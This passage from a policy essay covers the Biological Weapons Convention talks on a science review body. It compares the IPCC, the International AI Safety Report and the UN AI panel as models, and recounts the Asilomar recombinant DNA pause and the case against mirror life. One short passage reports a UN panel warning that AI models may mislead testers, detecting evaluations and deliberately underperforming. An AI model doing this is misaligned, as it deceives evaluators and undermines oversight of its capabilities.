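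On 18 August 2026, delegates discussing renewal accepted the paragraph except for the words "by consensus", according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. The chair, Ambassador Meyer of Brazil, had set aside the question of consensus for the week so that other work could continue, but it kept coming up. At the closing meeting on 21 August, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia wanted an entire paragraph on the science body to stay in brackets because it saw a link to the principle of consensus. Germany asked for brackets around the consensus wording itself.

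The October text on the cooperation mechanism contains both possible rules, which helps explain the two sides' positions. In one place the steering group "will conduct its work by consensus", and in another it "will make every effort" to do so. The second wording leaves room for a vote if those efforts fail.

The role of the experts has also narrowed since October. The earlier draft had the body monitor science and report to the members. By August the text had it report "through the Review Group, upon their request". The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) had recommended letting members give the body new tasks flexibly and letting the experts offer advice on their own initiative. The experts can't offer such advice if they must wait for a request. This matters for AI because specialists are likely to notice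 a problem first, and diplomats can't ask about something they haven't heard of.

The case for consensus is serious. A finding that Russian, Iranian, Chinese and American experts had all accepted would be very hard to dismiss as one side's propaganda. The OPCW's 2021 decision on aerosolised drugs lacked that advantage because it passed over Russia's opposition. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so it depends mostly on willing cooperation. Consensus also reassures smaller countries that the large ones won't outvote them on access to technology.

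The argument for consensus is much stronger for big decisions, such as whether to create the body, than for routine ones. A 15-person study group's findings can be credible without every government approving its members. Governments could agree by consensus in 2027 on rules that let the body run without further vetoes until the next conference.

### A report every year or every five years

In the dispute over reporting, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, South Korea, Panama and Singapore wanted the science body to report to governments every year. Russia, Cuba and Iran wanted the five-yearly Review Conference to consider the reports. Russia cited Article XII of the treaty, which gives Review Conferences the job of taking new science into account. The UK replied that saving up five annual reports would make the advice much less valuable. Panama pointed out that nobody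 proposed to wait five years before approving cooperation projects.

On 18 August the chair asked whether he could remove the square brackets from a paragraph, and nobody objected. Some delegations thought he meant to delete the bracketed words, under which the reports would go to the Review Conference. Others thought the words would stay and only the brackets would be removed. When several delegations realised what they had apparently accepted, they asked to undo it. Russia then withdrew its own agreement, and the chair said they had lost half an hour for nothing.

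They settled the matter the next day in a small group that Pakistan led. According to CBW Events, the Review Group would report to the members annually, and the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. This gave each side the document it wanted, which is a good result for a consensus negotiation.

The process may still be slow. Under the October timetable, the Review Group meets within 90 days of the members' annual December meeting, and the Committee meets later in the year. If the Committee's report has to go back through the Review Group, it might wait until early the following year. Germany had raised this problem about a similar proposal from Iran. Unless the Review Group passed the report on in writing, a topic assigned in December 2027 could then reach the annual meeting only in December 2029, when the AI models in the report would be out of date.

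### Choosing the experts

Delegates also disagreed about regional and gender balance. The existing wording asked only for "due reflection" of "equitable geographical representation", and Niger wanted the text to require it. Many delegations supported this. Cuba, South Africa, Panama, Algeria, Thailand and Spain also wanted a reference to gender balance. Russia and Iran preferred wording about equal opportunities for men and women, and China would accept either. The United States wanted none of this language and declined to join a consensus on it.

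Pakistan's group produced a compromise by 21 August, but Spain objected that it weakened the reference to gender, and Panama and others wanted the regional reference back. The case for the regional reference is partly scientific. Uganda's delegate said his country had many outbreaks and he would be shocked if people discussed matters affecting Uganda without it. AI tools can learn only from biological data that somebody has collected, so people who know which countries are missing from the data would improve an assessment of the tools.

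Experts on the Committee would need replacing regularly. Under the October draft, they would generally serve for three years, and a conference that meets every five years would appoint the Committee, whose term is left blank. With three-year terms, every seat would fall vacant before the next conference. That draft let the conference's president choose substitutes after consulting governments. By August, the proposal was for the conference to approve a reserve list of up to ten people. On 18 August, Russia didn't object to the list itself but wouldn't confirm the proposal, because it was holding back several paragraphs until another delegation accepted a different one.

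By the end of the week, delegates had agreed that members could meet informally to fill a vacancy, which would save the cost of a formal meeting. They accepted two of the paragraphs that Pakistan's group brought to the closing meeting, but only without the words "by consensus". If those words are restored, a single government could keep a seat empty by objecting.

The longest argument on 18 August was about conflicts of interest. Under the text, each expert would submit a statement about any activity that could affect their impartiality. The chair asked what would happen if an expert did not declare shares in a large biological company, and whether members would blame the expert or the government that had nominated the expert.

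Russia saw no need for the paragraph. It said it had no such practice at home, that the nominating government should be responsible, and that people could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work. Cuba thought nobody could check the statements. Canada replied that scientists make them all the time, and Australia thought even an unenforceable rule would encourage good practice. The United States argued that a declared interest needn't disqualify anyone, because the most useful experts often have one. India suggested making the statements voluntary.

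France and the UK made proposals that would have answered the chair. France wanted experts to submit their statements before their appointment, so that governments could take them into account. The UK suggested that the chair of the relevant group should review the membership of anyone who made an incomplete or inaccurate statement. The chair's own October draft had gone further, letting the science body's leaders suspend or dismiss an expert who broke its code of conduct and letting governments decide on unresolved conflicts. Germany reminded the meeting that earlier versions had dealt with the problem and that delegates had since deleted the language, which left the rule without a means of enforcement.

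Russia's worry about false accusations is reasonable in a body where hostile governments would nominate the experts. But making the statement voluntary doesn't prevent such accusations, and a compulsory one at least gives an honest expert a record to point to. CBW Events, whose writer has made such statements himself, notes that an inaccurate one can damage an expert's reputation and chances of future work. For AI, the statement should cover consulting fees and shares in AI developers, which a form written with drug companies in mind could easily miss.

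### The price of a package

The science body can't be approved separately from the proposed cooperation mechanism. The 2022 conference created the mandates for both together, and in August delegates reordered paragraphs so that the two texts would mirror each other. Many developing countries care more about the cooperation mechanism, which would help members get equipment, training and technology for peaceful biology. Each side therefore has a reason to withhold agreement on the part the other side wants.

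This ties advice on AI to old quarrels about trade. The hardest is over what diplomats call unilateral coercive measures, mainly economic and trade sanctions. Some importing countries also want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment, while exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse if they think a sale could contribute to a weapon. India, which helped to lead this group, described the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. The two sides reached a provisional understanding within the group, but when India presented it to the full meeting, the United States wasn't ready to accept one paragraph, and delegates argued over whether another should say "may", "should" or "will".

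Delegations split along different lines over who could donate to the cooperation fund. The Netherlands wanted the fund to accept donations from bodies such as the European Union, and warned that it would probably not contribute itself if the EU couldn't. On 18 August the United States objected to accepting money from sources other than member states, while every other delegation that spoke on the point favoured more donors. India recalled that the fund was originally going to be financed by compulsory contributions, and that supporters had already given this up to get consensus.

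None of this has anything to do with whether an AI model can design a virus, but bundling has some logic. Without the cooperation mechanism, a number of governments might see the science body as a way for rich countries to justify more restrictions, and the consensus rule would let them block it. Including the mechanism gives them a reason to agree. The disadvantage is that the science body now depends on settling disputes, some of them decades old, over which its supporters have little influence.

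The negotiating method makes this worse for small delegations. In August the chair ran several groups at once, though some countries had only one person available. Australia said at the closing meeting that it was seeing one text for the first time because it hadn't been able to attend every group. It accepted the text later that afternoon. Under consensus, unlike majority voting, a delegation that missed the talks can still reopen the deal when it returns.

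### An AI system for verification

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by developing an AI verification system that everyone could trust. This was a change of tone for the United States, which had rejected the protocol in 2001.

The October draft would set up another working group, on compliance and verification, which would be a natural place to study the idea. The group would consider compulsory declarations, site visits, investigations and new technology that might make new kinds of checks possible. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on almost all of this list of subjects. CBW Events reports that the US statement on verification that week raised questions about the phrase "legally binding". India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all members.

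AI could plausibly help a small staff compare thousands of pages of declarations, scientific papers and trade records. But it can only work with the records it gets, and a government running a secret programme will leave that programme out. Rival countries would also want to know who trained the system, on what data, and whether its owner could change it without telling them. Somebody would still have to visit any laboratory the system flagged, and the treaty has no inspectors.

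The new working group would decide by consensus. It would normally report to the Eleventh Review Conference, which the chair expects in 2032, seven years after the speech. If members asked for a special conference, it could consider the report sooner.

Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026), a briefing from an organisation of scientists concerned with weapons, treats science review as one of three things the convention needs, along with verification and a proper institution. The October text would give members the science review, a new round of talks about verification, and a promise to keep exploring options for an institution.

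### The position on 4 December 2026

At the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the Working Group's draft report, either formally (marked in green) or informally (marked in yellow). The chair put the figure at 98.2 per cent when he included bracketed text.

These figures measure the amount of text, not its importance. The words "by consensus" are a tiny part of the document, but they could determine whether one government can close the science body. The powers of the members' annual meeting, the sanctions language, the sources of the cooperation fund, and regional and gender balance were also unsettled when the session ended.

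Even the green text is provisional. Under a routine diplomatic practice, delegates agree to individual paragraphs on the assumption that they will later agree to the whole report. If they don't, they aren't bound by any of the paragraphs. Yellow text is weaker still. On the first day of the August session, delegations refused to confirm several paragraphs they had accepted informally, and the chair told them to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

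UNODA lists the tenth session for 7 to 11 December 2026. As of 4 December the outcome was open. CBW Events notes that diplomats often make their final compromises only when a deadline is very close, but that negotiations have also failed because too much was left for the last few days. It also identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. Their ministers had agreed a week before the August meeting to cooperate more closely in several forums, including this one. The American positions on donors and on balance among the experts were also possible obstacles.

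Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic but that failure could make the whole process implode. He thought this would return them to where they were in 2021, before the Working Group existed. CBW Events reports that some individual delegates were already wondering about a different forum, and suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol has no article on cooperation, so a science panel there wouldn't need to be paired with a body for cooperation. The panel would have a narrower purpose, mainly to support investigations of alleged attacks, and would be poorly suited to assessing AI tools that nobody has yet misused.

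Even if the Working Group succeeds in December, it can only recommend the science body. The members would still have to decide whether to create it at the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, and they are due to set the conference dates at their annual meeting on 14 to 16 December. If the conference takes place late in 2027 and approves the body, governments will need time to nominate experts, and the Review Group and the Committee will each have to meet. Under the October timetable, the first annual report could reach governments in December 2028 at the earliest, six years after they decided to develop the mechanism.

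## Summarising science for governments: the climate and AI panels

While the BWC's members negotiate over a science body, two international panels already send governments expert reports on AI. Assessment panels like these weigh published research and summarise it for many readers, usually without doing new research. An advisory board such as the OPCW's reports to a particular official, who can act on its advice. Nobody has to act on an assessment panel's report or even reply to it, so the panel has influence only if governments that disagree about policy accept its account of the facts.

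Before choosing a model, BWC members need to agree on why they want a review, who it is for and how they will use it, according to Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021), in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*. They compared 20 science bodies for UNIDIR and surveyed the BWC's members. Of the 42 governments that replied, 39 supported a systematic review of science, but for different reasons. Twenty-three preferred a limited group of experts and 12 a body open to everyone. Fewer than a quarter of the members replied, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

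People who want a panel for AI or biology often have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind. It is the best-known assessment panel, and its procedures are unusually elaborate.

### How the climate panel writes a report

The UN's weather and environment agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. Scientists write its reports as volunteers. Its August 2021 report on the physical science of climate change shows how the process works.

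The first step is scoping, in which experts draft an outline and the member governments approve it. The governments approved the outline for this report in September 2017. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. For this report, the bureau chose 234 authors from 66 countries.

IPCC authors assess research that journals have accepted by a fixed date, which was 31 January 2021 for this report. The report cites more than 14,000 publications. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The authors have to consider every comment and record what they did about it. This report received 78,007 comments, or about 333 for each author. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments properly, and the IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and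 replies.

Even with this much checking, the IPCC's 2007 report on the effects of climate change included a claim, with no sound scientific basis, that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010, and an outside review that year led it to tighten its procedures and adopt a policy on conflicts of interest.

The authors also grade their findings by whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. Together these two judgements give one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Where they can estimate a probability, the authors use fixed terms. "Likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent, and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent.

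Confidence is different from probability. A statistician can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about the coin might also guess 50 per cent, but with very low confidence.

Finally, government delegates meet to approve the short summary for policymakers, line by line and by consensus. The scientists in the room can reject any change that contradicts the full report. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without negotiating its sentences.

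### What line-by-line approval buys

A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it later. In March 2023 governments approved a summary with figures for the emission cuts that would limit warming to 1.5°C. That December, in their joint decision at the UN climate conference in Dubai, they recognised the need for cuts of 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035 from 2019 levels, both figures taken from the summary. Negotiators still argued about who should make the cuts, but they had agreed figures to start from.

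Approval does not guarantee support. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it. None of them showed that the science was wrong, so approval may have limited how they could object.

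Getting governments to agree takes time. The meeting that approved the March 2023 summary overran by two days, and some delegates from poorer countries had to leave before the end. In February 2025, governments approved outlines for the three main reports of the next cycle but couldn't agree on when the authors should finish them.

Government approval also weakens the summary. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by national income. The figures bore on who should pay for emissions cuts, and they remained in the full report. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers rather than for them. He complained that delegates had deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on his subject.

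Most approvals go better than the one in Berlin. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with final texts and found that summaries usually grew during government review and approval, by 17 to 53 per cent in recent reports. Text shrank mainly where the politics were most sensitive. Such cuts could be a problem in biology, where an assessment might cover the research of governments that are accusing one another of breaking a treaty.

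Softened wording can also be strengthened later. In 1995, after objections from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, IPCC delegates agreed to call human influence on the climate "discernible" rather than "appreciable", which scientists had proposed earlier. In 2021, delegates approved a statement calling human influence on warming "unequivocal". The IPCC could strengthen its statements gradually over 26 years because it was describing the same atmosphere throughout.

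### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have much less control over the text of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for the series. The UK government commissioned it, and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which has over 200 pages and 1,451 references.

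Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. The nominees advise the independent experts, who have full discretion over the content, so no government can remove a figure it dislikes.

No government has to endorse the report's conclusions either, and nominating an adviser does not count as endorsement. Aryamehr Fattahi's summary for BISI, a British policy group, describes the report as backed by over 30 countries, which overstates both the number of countries and their commitment.

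The writers aim to inform policy without prescribing it. According to an Australian government page, the report makes no specific policy recommendations, but IISD describes it as recommending several layers of protection. Both descriptions are fair, because the writers explain that single safeguards often fail, which comes close to recommending several.

The reports follow the calendar of international AI summits. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second full edition on 3 February 2026. The 2026 edition was meant to inform a summit in India later that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). This timing means the reports come out when ministers and their staff are paying attention, an advantage most expert bodies lack.

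Even a yearly report can be out of date when it appears. The writers finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out eight weeks later, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, which did far better than earlier models on several difficult tests of reasoning and programming. Bengio added a note about these results. The team then published two short updates, one in October 2025 on capabilities and risks and one in November 2025 on safeguards. Short updates are sensible because they let the team correct one chapter without rewriting the others.

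### How its account of biology changed

The January 2025 edition already described language models that could write technical plans that evaluators preferred to plans by experts with PhDs. It added that the models' practical usefulness to novices was uncertain.

The 2026 edition put more weight on what developers had done, including the safeguards that several companies added as a precaution in 2025. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes "a fundamental shift in AI's relationship with biological research" between the two editions.

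The 2026 edition still finds "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI models' biological abilities increase danger in the real world, because producing a weapon involves practical obstacles, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*. The wording about capability became firmer because models had scored better on tests, but the wording about harm changed much less because there was little new evidence about it. A reader who notices only the firmer wording about capability will think that scientists have become surer of the danger than they have.

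According to Fattahi's summary, the 2026 edition also reports that 23 per cent of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. This figure measures hazard rather than risk, and it covers only the high-performing tools, which are a minority of the 1,107 tools in the count cited earlier.

An IPCC-style confidence grade on figures like this would let a minister see at once that the evidence for high test scores is much stronger than the evidence for physical harm.

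### The UN panel on AI

The United Nations now has its own AI panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up without a vote on 26 August 2025. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve as individuals for three years. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest before their appointment, and members must keep their disclosures current. France wanted similar rules for the BWC's experts.

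The Secretary-General ran an open call and proposed 40 people to the General Assembly. More than 2,600 people had applied, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations. Paraguay and the United States voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The American delegate objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, and said that her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The complaint about transparency has some merit, because three UN organisations reviewed the applications before the Secretary-General proposed his list. The concern about ceding authority is misplaced, because the panel has none. It can summarise existing research in one report a year and in thematic briefs "as it deems necessary".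 Its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

The vote matters more for what it shows about the panel's access to evidence from AI companies. The United States is the government best placed to help the panel get that evidence, but it opposed the panel's appointment, even though two American scientists sit on it. According to the panel's own report, the country has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

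The General Assembly can vote, which gives the panel one great advantage over the proposed BWC body. Two opponents could not stop the appointments. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate during a review in its 82nd session, which starts in September 2027, and one hostile government could not end it then either.

The panel's finances are less secure. The resolution calls for the UN to support it within existing resources and encourages voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The first report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, as donors.

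### A first report in three months

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented the findings to governments that month at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva.

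The members reached what they call "broad consensus", which didn't require each of them to endorse every point. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that Ressa told reporters the panel had been deliberately cautious and had required broad scientific agreement before including a finding. Broad consensus is quicker to reach than full consensus because one member can't hold up the report, but readers can't tell which members disagreed with which findings. The panel's task includes documenting disagreements, so it should attach dissenting views to its next report, as the US biosecurity board did in 2012.

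Writing so fast also let small errors through. The executive summary compares the jobs of 2018 with those of 1945 to show how many are new, while the chapter on the economy uses 1940 for what appears to be the same finding. The discrepancy hardly matters for employment policy, but a similar error in a passage identifying dangerous biological tools could matter a great deal, so a three-month schedule would need extra checking of such passages.

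### What the UN panel covers in biology

The panel reports that AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and that over 3 million researchers use them. It discusses misuse much more briefly than such benefits. The executive summary includes biotechnology in a list of fields where AI might help malicious novices, and a box on cyberattacks mentions biological threats in passing. The panel lists chemical and biological misuse by non-state groups among the subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions.

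That entry first claims that studies show AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold for developing and deploying bioengineered agents", but it cites none of them. The claim fits the results of computer-based tests but goes beyond what Hong and colleagues found in their laboratory trial, which did not test deployment. The second half of the entry is better supported. It says that the actual extent of the risk, and the conditions in which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood".

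Governments shouldn't treat the two AI panels as independent sources. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the two agree about biology, it may be because they are reading the same few studies.

The UN panel also can't study military uses of AI. A June 2025 draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), said the resolution "focuses on" the non-military domain, but the final text limits the panel's own activities to that domain. The panel concluded that its mandate excludes chemical and biological misuse to the extent that the misuse concerns the military.

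The mandate therefore covers terrorist groups but not governments' secret weapons programmes, although both might use the same model. The panel can still assess how the model helps skilled or unskilled users, because the answer doesn't depend on who employs them. It can't assess which governments are likely to misuse the model, a question that falls under the BWC, which has no one to answer it.

Another limitation is that the resolution calls for members with outstanding knowledge of AI and related fields but doesn't require a biologist. Nine rapporteurs from elsewhere in the UN helped with the first report, but none came from WHO or the disarmament office.

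| Panel | Who chooses the experts | What governments can do to the text | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | An elected bureau of scientists chooses from nominees | Approve or block each line of the summary | About four years for the 2021 report, from approved outline to publication |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair leads the experts; governments nominate only the advisers | Comment through their advisers | About a year between editions |
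| UN panel on AI | The General Assembly appoints people from the Secretary-General's list | Nothing directly | Three months for the first report, then yearly |

### Whether AI and biology need "an IPCC"

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. They wanted an independent, expert-led body to give governments an objective account of what AI can do. The idea is appealing because most governments can't test an advanced model themselves, and a company's account of its own product is a poor substitute for independent testing.

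AI now has two equivalents of the IPCC, if that means only a regular, independent summary of research, but biology has none of its own. The IPCC's full process, including line-by-line approval, is a bad fit for AI-enabled biology because the field differs from climate in three ways.

Climate scientists can usually check one another's conclusions against published measurements. A panel that reads 14,000 papers on the climate learns most of what is known about it, but much of the evidence on AI and biology is unpublished. The UN's AI panel complains that government experts mainly receive the test data that AI developers choose to share.

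AI models can also mislead their testers, a problem climate scientists do not face because measuring the atmosphere does not change how it behaves. The UN panel warns that some models may detect when they are being tested and could deliberately perform worse.

The second difference is speed. Governments approved the outline of the IPCC's physical science report almost four years before the report was published. On the same timetable, a biology report published in August 2026 would have followed an outline from September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The IPCC can produce special reports faster, but the one on 1.5°C still took nearly three years from the request. AI can improve a great deal in that time. In cybersecurity, for example, leading models scored 22.6 per cent on one test of finding software flaws in 2025 and 83.1 per cent a year later, according to the UN panel.

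Governments could keep the IPCC's procedure and shorten the review. The approval meeting is harder to shorten, because delegates often have to consult officials at home about a sentence, and a government that benefits from delay has no reason to hurry.

The third difference is that a biology report would help attackers if it explained exactly which obstacle stops most novices and how an AI model might remove it. Oil-producing countries may look for wording to weaken in a climate summary, but no one can use its account of sea-level rise to cause the harm it describes. Following the IPCC's practice of publishing every draft and review comment would increase the risk, because reviewers' requests for more detail would show where dangerous information had been left out.

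Line-by-line approval could also let a government with a weapons programme remove a warning sign from the summary while claiming to improve its wording.

The IPCC's confidence scale would transfer much better, and it requires neither secrecy nor a treaty. The grades below illustrate how it might apply to four claims about AI and biology, based on the evidence available in late 2026. A panel could reasonably choose other grades.

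| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models help novices with biology tasks at a computer | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Models from mid-2025 did not give novices a very large advantage in a laboratory | Limited, with one large trial | Medium | Low to medium |
| Models from 2026 would help novices more in a laboratory | Limited, with no new trial | Medium | Low |
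| AI has already made a human-caused pandemic more likely | Limited | Low | Very low |

In the last row, very low confidence in the claim means that experts have little basis for saying whether AI has raised the probability or by how much. A busy official could easily take it to mean that the danger is small. A report using the scale would need to explain this beside the table, since many readers will never open an annex on method.

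The IPCC also has a less famous task force, probably more useful as a model here, that writes the methods countries use to count greenhouse gas emissions. Under the Paris climate agreement, governments report emissions using those guidelines, so Brazil and Japan can disagree about policy but still measure emissions in the same way. A panel could write similar guidelines for measuring uplift in biology and keep the test questions private.

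Methods are also better suited to government approval than findings, because methods change more slowly than AI models do. A government that had approved a method would find it harder to dismiss the results, which is the main benefit the IPCC gets from its approval meetings. The experts could then apply the method to new models and publish within weeks, without asking delegates to negotiate each result.

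The IPCC also has an obvious audience, the climate negotiators, who meet every year and have treaty obligations to work out. The UN panel presents its report at a dialogue lasting up to two days, after which the co-chairs write a summary. This is quick and free of vetoes by the BWC's standards, but it leaves nobody responsible for acting on the report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar problem once its summit is over.

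Governments could try out a biology assessment through the UN panel instead of founding a new one. The panel says it is ready to take on tasks from member states. It can also issue a thematic brief whenever it thinks one is necessary, so no single government could veto the subject. Its planned topics include the environment and child safety but not biology. The resolution lets it form working groups and consult outside experts informally, which would help with its shortage of biologists.

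The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could have a brief on biological misuse by non-state groups ready for the next Global Dialogue, which its *Preliminary Report* page lists for May 2027 in New York. The panel would first have to decide who checks the draft for dangerous detail, because its founding resolution provides no procedure for that.

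## Scientists asking for restraint: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Assessment panels describe the evidence and leave decisions to governments. Occasionally, scientists have judged a line of research too dangerous and asked their colleagues to stop or limit it. They can ask for a pause, which stops certain experiments for a time, as influenza researchers did over H5N1 in 2012. They can also ask for a restriction, which lets work continue under safety rules, or a permanent limit, which rules out a goal altogether. A pause is the easiest to get because it only delays scientists' work, but somebody still has to decide what happens when it ends.

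### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg couldn't rule out the danger, so he postponed the experiment.

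By 1973 other Californian researchers had found a much easier way to join DNA and copy it in bacteria. Scientists who heard about this at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or put DNA from animal viruses into them. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting.

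As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied, although the letter had no legal force. It helped that few groups could do the experiments, that most of them depended on public grants, and that the pause lasted only about seven months.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg organised it with the molecular biologist Maxine Singer and others. About 140 people attended, mostly biologists, with some lawyers and physicians. On the last evening the lawyers explained that a scientist whose experiment made someone ill could be sued, and many accounts credit this talk with persuading undecided participants. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now argued against restrictions.

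The next morning most participants agreed that the research should resume under rules matched to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Scientists would still avoid a few experiments, such as those with genes from the most dangerous pathogens.

NIH's new committee first met the day after the conference ended, and NIH issued guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The guidelines were binding for scientists who received NIH money, and companies followed them voluntarily. NIH began to relax them in the late 1970s, after scientists had gained much more experience with the technique without any known harm to the public.

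The feared accidents never happened, either because the precautions worked or because the danger had been small. Later evidence mostly suggests that the danger was small. The pause was still reasonable, since nobody knew this in 1974 and seven months was a short time to wait to find out more.

### What Asilomar left out

The standard criticism is that the organisers kept two large subjects off the agenda, one of which was deliberate misuse. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the meeting. But the Soviet Union, which had sent scientists to Asilomar, was secretly expanding a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and laboratory safety rules could not prevent that.

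The other was public consent. The people making the decision wanted to do the research, and almost nobody spoke for laboratory workers or the people who lived nearby. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings on a laboratory planned at Harvard and halted the riskier work for several months. It appointed a review board of non-specialist residents, who studied the subject and recommended letting the research proceed with some extra safeguards. Members of the public could evidently handle the question, and scientists had less reason to fear them than many had thought.

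Defenders of Asilomar reply that it succeeded because its scope was narrow. The participants knew a lot about bacteria and laboratories, and they all wanted to get back to work. If they had also tried to settle questions about biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes, they would probably have ended the four-day meeting without agreeing on any rules. This argument justifies postponing the other questions, but not treating an agreement on laboratory safety as if it had answered them.

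### The case against mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. In mirror life, these molecules would all have the opposite handedness. No one has made a mirror organism, but chemists already make some mirror-image molecules.

The idea of mirror life attracted enthusiasts for years. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the popular book *Regenesis*, by George Church and Ed Regis, presented mirror life as naturally self-contained because it would hardly interact with other living things. This argument did not account for the need of immune systems and predators to interact with a microbe to stop it. Church later helped write the warning against mirror life.

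The warning came in December 2024, when Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published their assessment in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. The 38 authors included specialists in synthetic biology, immunology, ecology, evolution, planetary science and biosecurity, according to Stanford University (2024). Some of them also work on AI and biology, including Tom Inglesby and Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins. Their argument has six premises:

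1. Somebody could eventually make a mirror bacterium.
2. It could survive outside the laboratory, though it could use fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria.
3. The viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check would have little effect on it.
4. The immune systems of people, animals and plants would struggle to recognise it, so it could infect many species.
5. Neither containment nor medicine could reduce the danger to an acceptable level.
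6. The organism would offer few benefits that people can't get from mirror molecules alone.

The first premise allows some time. Accounts of the assessment put the organism at least a decade away, and perhaps as many as three.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. *Microbial Primer*, a review of the subject, explains that a host without an effective immune response would be a warm, nutrient-rich place to grow, so even a bacterium with no toxins could be extremely dangerous. Most antibiotics would probably not work either. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an opinion article from the National University of Singapore, adds that chemists could make mirror versions of antibiotics, but that these would work much less well without help from the patient's immune system. *Microbial Primer* also supports the fifth premise, noting that pathogens sometimes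 escape from high-security laboratories.

Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in biological safeguards, ZME Science reported. According to *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on a symposium in Tokyo, they opposed creating mirror life unless new data dispelled the concerns. They were therefore asking for a limit with no end date.

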